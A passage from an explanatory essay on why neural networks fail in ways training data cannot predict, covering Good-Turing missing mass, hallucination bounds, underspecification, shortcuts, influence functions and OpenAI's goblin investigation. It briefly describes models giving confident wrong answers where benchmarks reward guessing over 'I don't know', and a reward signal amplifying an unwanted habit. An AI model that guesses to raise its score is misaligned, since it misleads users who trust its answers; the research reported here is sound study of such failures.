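It may seem impossible to measure something that is not in the data. Yet there is a simple estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next input is of a kind never seen before. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose a vehicle has recorded 50,000 scenes and somebody has sorted them into kinds. If 400 kinds occurred exactly once, the estimate is that 400 / 50,000, or 0.8%, of new scenes will be of a kind that the collection lacks.

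This works because a scene removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next scene. Its kind is absent from the remaining scenes only if that kind occurred exactly once. This is true of 400 of the 50,000 scenes, so the chance of removing such a scene is 0.8%.

The algebra is short. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a scene is of kind *i*, and let *n* be the number of scenes. The probability that kind *i* does not occur in *n* − 1 independent scenes is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). After *n* − 1 scenes, the expected missing mass is therefore

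sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1).

Kind *i* occurs exactly once in *n* scenes if it fills one of the *n* places and none of the others, which has probability *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by *n* gives the sum above for a collection with one scene fewer, which makes almost no difference when *n* is large.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites a proof that the estimate is usually within about 1/√*n* of the true missing mass, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the probabilities of the kinds. For 50,000 scenes, 1/√*n* is about 0.45 percentage points, which is a rather loose guarantee for an estimate of 0.8%.

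The estimate also assumes that observations are independent, which is often untrue of real data. If the vehicle saves ten nearly identical pictures of every scene and each counts as an observation, no kind will occur just once and the estimate will be zero. Removing duplicates too thoroughly leaves one example of each kind and pushes the estimate to 100%.

The observations must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Grass lined the whole of Pomerleau's short stretch of highway, so nearly every picture would have been of a familiar kind. The estimate would have been close to zero, which would have been accurate for that stretch but not for the full drive, which included the bridge.

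The missing mass also depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. It is 100% if every distinct picture is its own kind, because each has occurred only once, and practically zero if the only kinds are "day" and "night". A radiologist who had not thought of drains would have put all the pneumothoraces in one kind and found nothing missing.

Even when its assumptions hold, the estimate gives only the share of inputs that belong to kinds missing from the collection. It doesn't identify those kinds, because it is based on the 400 kinds seen once, which the collection nearly missed but did include. The error formula also needs the network's error rate on the missing kinds, which the estimate doesn't provide. If the network gets all of them right, the missing 0.8% of inputs adds nothing to the total error. If the network gets 60% of them wrong, as with the bridges, those inputs add 0.48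 percentage points.

### Facts that language models have seen once

Kalai and Vempala found a case in which that error rate can be worked out for language models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large collection. The result is a base model. Kalai and Vempala wanted to know how many plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, to expect from a base model even if its training text contained no errors.

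Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good-Turing estimate is then that about 20% of further statements from the same source would give the birthday of somebody whose birthday is missing from the text. A model that imitates the source well will make such statements about as often as the source does, but it has to guess the date. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

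Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the singleton rate, the share of those examples whose question appears with an answer only once. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training data give to the answers that the model rates above a threshold.

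With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8% because the third term is larger. The bound is close to the best possible for large *N*, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above *s*.

The singleton rate is easy to misread because it is a fraction of statements, not of people. Suppose a text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 ten times each. A fifth of the people are singletons, but they account for only 200 of the 8,200 statements, so the singleton rate is about 2.4%.

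The argument applies only to arbitrary facts. It does not cover arithmetic, for example, where a model can learn a rule that works for cases it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they tend to occur more than once in the training text. Titles of published papers usually appear more than once, yet language models have been notorious for inventing them. Those errors must have another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many details.

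The result also allows for finished products that do not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it is not calibrated in their sense. Developers follow pretraining with further training, which can reduce hallucinations but make the model less calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated before this stage and less so after it.

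Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They measure how often a model produces statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that produces such statements will hallucinate with high probability. More training data alone does not prevent this.

However, the theorem depends on an unusual definition of a fact. Both papers define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that has learned something about the world can often distinguish likely statements from unlikely ones. The theorem is therefore much more convincing for isolated details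 than for knowledge in general.

Common tests can hide these errors through both their choice of questions and their scoring. A test of famous birthdays will find few mistakes, because the training text repeats those dates many times. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One answers "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The other guesses, gets five right and scores 85, despite giving 15 false answers. If the test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, one of the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose, the guessing model would score −50.

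## Why can't failures be predicted from the training data?

Thin training data explains some of a network's failures, but not all of them. Pomerleau's driving network had seen hardly any guardrails and steered badly beside them, and a language model can only guess a birthday that its training text never gives. Because other failures have different causes, a developer can't predict them all by counting the examples of each kind of input.

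But networks also fail where examples are plentiful, as the limb X-ray model often did on degenerative joint disease. And networks often succeed on inputs they have never seen. In September 2026, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reported that the models answered newly written questions as accurately as published ones, which could have been in their training text. (A newly written question may still test familiar material, of course.)

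It is also hard to say what counts as thin data, because nearly every input is new. Even if each of the 960 points in ALVINN's camera picture could only be bright or dark, there would be about 10^289 possible pictures, and Pomerleau's store of training pictures held 200 at a time. Almost every input a network receives in use therefore falls between or beyond its training examples, where the training data does not determine what the network does.

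### Many functions fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples involves no network at all, only a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

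β − 1/*D*

The early case counts determine this difference, but not β or *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days, so the early data cannot show which pair is right. Later the two epidemics diverge. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β × *D*, which is about 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the pair they got depended on the starting value of *D* in the search.

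A network has far more adjustable numbers than this, and training normally starts them at random values. To see how much these starting values matter, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies used the same code and pictures and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run.

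They then gave the 50 networks several stress tests, which check how a network behaves under a condition missing from the ordinary test set. Most of the tests added a severe distortion to the ordinary test pictures. One, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
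| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network two standard deviations above average would score 24.5% on pixelated pictures, while one two standard deviations below would score 14.9%. The same two networks would have almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the small differences there did not reliably correlate with accuracy on distorted pictures.

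All 50 networks had the same training data, so the data cannot explain why one handles pixelation better than another. This is the main reason inspecting the data is not enough to predict a particular network's failures.

The training data still helps predict some failures. Accuracy fell from 76% to about 20% across the whole group, and anyone might have guessed that networks trained on clear photographs would struggle with badly pixelated ones. The differences between networks were much smaller than that fall, and they were tiny when only brightness changed. However, changing the seed reveals only some of the functions that would fit the data, so the experiment probably understates how much such networks can differ.

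Two of the networks, chosen at random, also gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. Bigger models don't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger collection. The copies were far more accurate on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5%, but their accuracy on pictures with altered contrast varied more than the small networks' had, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

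D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The training pictures came from four types of camera. On pictures from a fifth type, the networks' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set, and they calculated that the smaller number of pictures (287) was unlikely to explain this. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth. A hospital that used the fifth type could not have told from the standard test which of the two it was getting.

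### Two features that fit equally well

Shortcuts are easier to understand in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has to choose between steering right (*y* = +1) and steering left (*y* = −1), using two features of the picture. The feature *x*₁ comes from the painted line and *x*₂ from the grass. The network calculates

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and steers right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

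On the training road, both features always match the correct answer, so *x*₁ = *y* and *x*₂ = *y*. The score is then (*w*₁ + *w*₂) × *y*, which has the correct sign whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ is positive. The weights (1, 0) use only the line and the weights (0, 1) use only the grass. Both get every training picture right and give each one the same score, so their confidence is also the same.

A held-out test set from the same road doesn't distinguish the two networks either. Both score 100% on it, and would even if the developer added a million more pictures from that road. Only pictures in which the two features disagree can reveal the difference. If the vehicle reaches a place where the grass is misleading, so that *x*₂ = −*y*, the first network is always right and the second is always wrong.

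Training favors some of these solutions over others. The grass covers a large part of the picture, so suppose its signal is three times as strong, with *x*₂ = 3*y* in training. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so *w*₂ grows three times as fast as *w*₁. If both start at zero, *w*₁ ends at some value *c* and *w*₂ at 3*c*. When the grass signal is reversed (*x*₂ = −3*y*), the score is (*c* − 9*c*) × *y* = −8*c* × *y*, and the network steers the wrong way. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites research showing that real networks similarly tend to learn easy features instead of the object itself when those features are enough to classify correctly.

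The same example shows how random starting weights can still affect a network after training. Whenever *w*₁ rises by one unit, *w*₂ rises by three, so the quantity 3*w*₁ − *w*₂ keeps its starting value throughout training. If training continues long enough, this value makes no difference on the training road, but it affects how much the finished network depends on the grass. A large network can have many such quantities.

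D'Amour and colleagues found a difference of this kind between copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained 100 versions to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. They then used sentences in which the pronoun's gender was irrelevant to the answer, and measured how closely each version's answers followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with almost the same accuracy relied on the association between gender and occupation to quite different degrees.

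*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, which may be common to all learning systems, including animals. D'Amour and colleagues agree that shortcuts are widespread but point out that the data makes only some of them necessary. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor who makes such a mark may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate classifier for those photographs therefore has to use the ink, and anyone who noticed the ink in the training data could have predicted the failure. With the line and the grass, a developer who noticed both features could conclude only that the network might depend on the grass.

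### A forecast that partly works

Another way to predict failures is to consider what a model was trained to do. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore predicted that they would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

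Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because only one sentence fits the coded message. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the sentence fits the code, and the second how common the sentence is in general. If the first factor were exactly zero for every wrong sentence, the second would make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exact. Suppose it puts the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.001 for a similar wrong one. If both sentences are equally common, the correct one wins by 900 to 1. If the wrong one is 10,000 times more common, it wins by about 11 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models literally make this calculation, only that they should behave roughly as if they did.)

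To test the idea, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site and made improbable versions by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 then had to decode messages written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

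McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, a version of the idea that models do worse where training data is thin. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's language game, and 23% into a rare variant.

These predictions were made from the training task and confirmed by experiment, but they only identify the harder of two inputs, without showing whether the model will fail on either. GPT-4 reversed more than half of the improbable lists correctly and failed on almost half of the probable ciphers. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which they expected plenty of mistakes, since there is no difference to measure when a model is nearly always right.

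OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

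The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For instance, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. McCoy and colleagues made some of the tests harder to check whether they had become too easy, and found that a gap remained. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

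*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still presents the forecast as a successful example of reasoning from the training task, though its cipher figures are for GPT-4. The o1-preview results are now two years old and don't settle whether the much stronger models of 2026 have the same weakness.

### Why people misjudge what a model will find difficult

Without a theory, people judge how hard a task is for a model by how hard it is for them, which works to some extent. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated each question's difficulty from what people expected, on a scale from 0 to 100, and put every question in 15 wordings. The models got worse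 as the questions became harder for people.

A model that can answer hard questions may still fail on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =". They found almost no level of difficulty at which the models stopped making mistakes. GPT-4 was an exception on science questions, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty. It improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got as many as 60% of the easiest questions right. Similarly, one Go program plays extremely well but lacks a concept familiar to amateurs.

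Older models often gave no usable answer to a question they could not handle, which made the failure obvious. The newer ones in the study usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People who checked the answers for Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. The only exceptions were easy sums and a range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

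Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another, which may help explain why they extend their trust too far. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

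The judgements were consistent enough that a small language model could learn to predict when people would change their minds, with an AUC of 0.81. But the judgements often did not match the models' abilities. In some cases, people saw Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly and became more confident about a second, which it then got wrong. For example, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also found one football player's final position after a series of swaps but got another player's wrong in a nearly identical puzzle.

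A more capable model can do worse in practice if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so it is always right. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics and ask it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, it is right only two-thirds of the time.

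To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They divided the average by its maximum possible value. A person who uses the model only when at least 50% confident corresponds to α = 1, and by this measure GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. For a person who requires 99% confidence, α is 99 and GPT-4 did worst, at 0.379.

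Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the second figure is close to people's average doubt that GPT-4 would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. On average, they were about 62% confident that it would. The ranking is weaker evidence, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. In addition, the beliefs were predicted by the small language model, and people's expectations may have changed since 2024 as they have gained experience. A different method, training a predictor on a model's actual mistakes, might do better than human intuition.

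### Which weaknesses newer models have overcome

The clearest improvement is on rare variants of simple tasks, where o1-preview had already closed most of the gap in 2024. In the 2026 genetics study, all five models also scored close to the maximum on multiple-choice questions. Their remaining errors were mostly on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families even gave the same wrong answers. The study suggests that overlapping training data might explain this, but it could not establish the cause. If it does, some failures are more predictable from the data than the experiments with random seeds imply, but comparing the models would not expose them.

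The evidence on easy questions is less complete. Zhou and colleagues' main study left out reasoning models and models that use tools such as calculators. They later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. The examples show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were, and all those models are now old.

Models still gave inconsistent results between runs in July 2026, when *Beyond accuracy* reported on twelve models used to automate assessment in medical education. Each model attempted the same job three times. Several completed it flawlessly on one run and failed to complete it on another, so a developer who had tested them only once could have ranked them among the best.

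## Can a failure be traced to its cause once it has appeared?

Once a failure has appeared, developers can work backwards from it to look for the cause. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually full record of its investigation into why its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

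The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

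Nerdy's instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

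This did not explain the goblins in other responses, because the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI therefore followed the rate of mentions over the course of training, and it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company concluded that the style had carried over. It also described how a habit like this can feed itself. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for it to imitate in later training, and if those answers contain goblins, the model learns to produce more of them. A search of such examples for the next model, GPT-5.5, turned up many goblins and gremlins, and also raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

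OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

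The evidence that the reward signal was the cause is good but indirect. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks call for goblins. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI does not report one. Its explanation of the spread is less certain, because carry-over would produce a parallel rise, but so would any other cause that acted on all responses.

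### Why this failure was easier than most

This failure was easier to trace because its symptom was a word, "goblin", which a simple program can count in millions of responses. A habit such as agreeing too readily with users can't be counted this way, so somebody has to judge each response.

OpenAI also knew which responses came from the Nerdy personality, because users had selected it. Without that record, the goblin mentions would have appeared only as a faint trend across all of ChatGPT. Oakden-Rayner had no record of which X-rays showed chest drains, so she had to label them herself. People outside OpenAI also noticed the goblins, but only the company could look up how its reward signals had scored each answer.

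Even with these advantages, OpenAI did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4, and somebody had to notice the goblins first. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) proposes having reasoning models study how users respond, to detect and diagnose failures that nobody is looking for. This doesn't require a list of suspicious words, but it probably works less well for errors that users don't notice.

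### Searching the data for an odd output

SII and Xinxu AI's *No Second Run* (2026) describes a search through the training data. A new team trained a language model from scratch in three months on 11.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Six processing pipelines, with more than 30 stages in all, turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets of training data. Two pilot models, whose training the team stopped early, produced some very odd text.

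Given only the word "deepseek", the model wrote something resembling an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service), then repeated one block of configuration text until it reached the length limit. When a user asked for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and answered that instead. Given only the heading "New Example", it kept writing almost identical division problems.

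Agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps, did most of the tracing. They collected odd outputs, wrote a detector for each pattern, and ran the detectors over all 1,053 subsets. The engineers decided which of the matching subsets to investigate first. For each one, the agents went back through the pipeline, inspecting the data at every stage until they found the source of the problem. They then proposed a fix, which the engineers could approve or send back, and the team re-evaluated the model after applying it.

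The three oddities had separate causes. The key and the repeated block came from configuration files that the code pipeline had not cleaned properly. The quiz came from a public question-and-answer collection that contained many machine-written questions in that form. The division problems came from a pipeline that generated practice problems from overly similar prompts.

The report doesn't record how often each oddity occurred before and after its fix, so it is hard to judge how well the fixes worked. The average score on 22 benchmarks did rise, from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run, measured each time after one trillion tokens. However, the team changed the data and the training settings together, and it acknowledges that the gain can't be attributed to any single fix. The team also says it made five diagnoses across the data, code and training settings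 in about a month, and that such work can otherwise take months. The comparison is an impression from experience, since nobody tried the same diagnoses without the agents.

All three oddities were mistakes in the data, which somebody could identify and correct. The search also relied on the bad output looking like the data that caused it. Such a search would not have helped Pomerleau, because his training pictures contained nothing that looked like a swerve at a bridge.

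### What if this example had been left out?

Developers can use data attribution to look for causes that may not resemble the output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the goal as working out how a model's prediction would change if developers altered or removed a particular training example.

The obvious way to test whether a training example caused a failure is to remove it and train the model again. This takes many training runs even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) tested only 50 of 1,024 text passages this way. Random choices during training also affect the result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with a different passage missing from each, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

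Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula. With a factor of 1/*n* for the number of training examples, it reads

change in error on the output ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(output)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(example)

Here *L* is the error, and its gradient ∇*L* lists how much the error would change if each weight increased slightly. The training example's gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, that example pushes each weight. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the training error curves around the trained weights, and multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of *H* shows how far the example moves the weights. Multiplying the result by the output's gradient gives the change in the output's error.

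For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which is its guess for every reading from an instrument. Training minimises half the squared error on 100 readings with an average of 3, so *w* ends up at 3 and *H* is 1. One of the readings is 6, and its gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. According to the formula, removing it would change *w* by −3/100, or −0.03. The true change is −3/99, or about −0.0303. For a new reading of 2, the gradient of the error is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimated effect of removing the 6 is to reduce that error by 0.03.

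This works well when the training error is shaped like a bowl and training reaches the bottom. A network's training error can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, and developers rarely train until the error stops falling. The Hessian is also huge. For ALVINN's 3,994 weights it would have had about 16 million entries, and for a billion weights it would have a billion billion. Practical methods therefore approximate it or leave it out.

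In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided these approximations by calculating exactly how a small change in the weight given to each example would carry through every step of training. To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the new model's errors with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small language model, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

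Influence can predict the effect of removing a small amount of training data very well, but the usual approximations lose much of that accuracy. For each output a developer wants to explain, the exact method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also becomes less accurate when more of the data is removed, such as 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom also had to keep all the random choices in training the same, because otherwise the retrained model would differ for reasons unrelated to the missing data, as D'Amour's 50 image classifiers did.

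### How well the estimates work on language models

A developer debugging a model wants to know which training examples taught it a particular behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods can find those examples. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a point of grammar. For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences highest.

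| What the model had learned | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences with that property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| The word order of questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | up to 35% |

A plain search program that ranks sentences by shared words scored 100% on "himself" and "herself". It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest.

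Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The results for facts were less clear. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

Many of the facts a model gets right may not trace back to particular sentences. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts that its training text supported right. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. It got 261 of those facts wrong but still got about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but models can also infer a fact from related ones or guess it. The new model also got roughly 160 facts right that the first had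 got wrong. For example, with Warsaw gone from much of the text, Prague could become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. These were small models, each trained once, so the proportions may differ in large ones.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for tracing what a model has learned back to its training documents. The researchers fine-tuned a model with about four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that only their own documents could have taught it these facts. When one document taught each fact, a well-known method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but when 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found less than 10%. A more elaborate method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents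 worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost nothing. Plain word matching did well throughout, because the invented names were easy to search for.

The trouble comes partly from how these methods measure error. Language models normally learn by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is the probability they give to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when the model gives the token a probability of 50% but only 0.01 at 99%. So when the model has learned a fact well, the token that states it may count for very little, and averaging over a long document dilutes its contribution further.

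Yu and colleagues replaced −log *p* with −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which removes the factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the share of right documents found by a simple method rose from 1% to 100%. Across several methods and datasets, the gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points. The new error measure also helped on a benchmark that the team had not designed.

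However, if 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them will probably change almost nothing, so even a perfect measurement of each document's effect could suggest that none of them mattered. The goblin habit was probably a case of this, because no single rewarded answer would have created it. A developer would have to measure the combined effect of groups of examples, and would first need some idea of how to group them.

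### Do explanations reveal a known bug?

Other methods examine what a trained network responds to. The most familiar ones for image classifiers produce a heat map showing which parts of a picture mattered most for the answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs and checked whether such maps revealed them.

To create one bug, the researchers trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The heat maps did highlight the background. To create another bug, they gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the correct label, so the maps were of little use for finding wrong labels.

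The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Most saw that the heat map for the classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. Its typical rating was 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound classifier. The testers firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

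In that experiment, the shortcut was visible in the pictures people looked at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder and more realistic case where people may not see the shortcut. For example, they trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to all the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Anyone who suspects the tag can check whether the heat map highlights it on a tagged X-ray, but without that suspicion, a person may look only at untagged X-rays. On those, the researchers could not reliably tell the faulty network's explanations from a sound network's.

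The study also tested shortcuts that are harder to see, such as a blurred background, and the methods did worse on these even when the tester knew what to look for. Some heat maps also falsely indicated that a sound network relied on a shortcut. Influence functions had the same difficulty with unknown shortcuts.

In a second study, 200 people judged classifiers with the help of different explanations. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only one method showed signs of helping, and only with visible shortcuts. This method measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, so the user must already suspect the right one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in reply that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

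### Looking inside language models

Researchers have recently looked for features inside language models. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers its units pass on while processing text. To find them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. People can often interpret these features.

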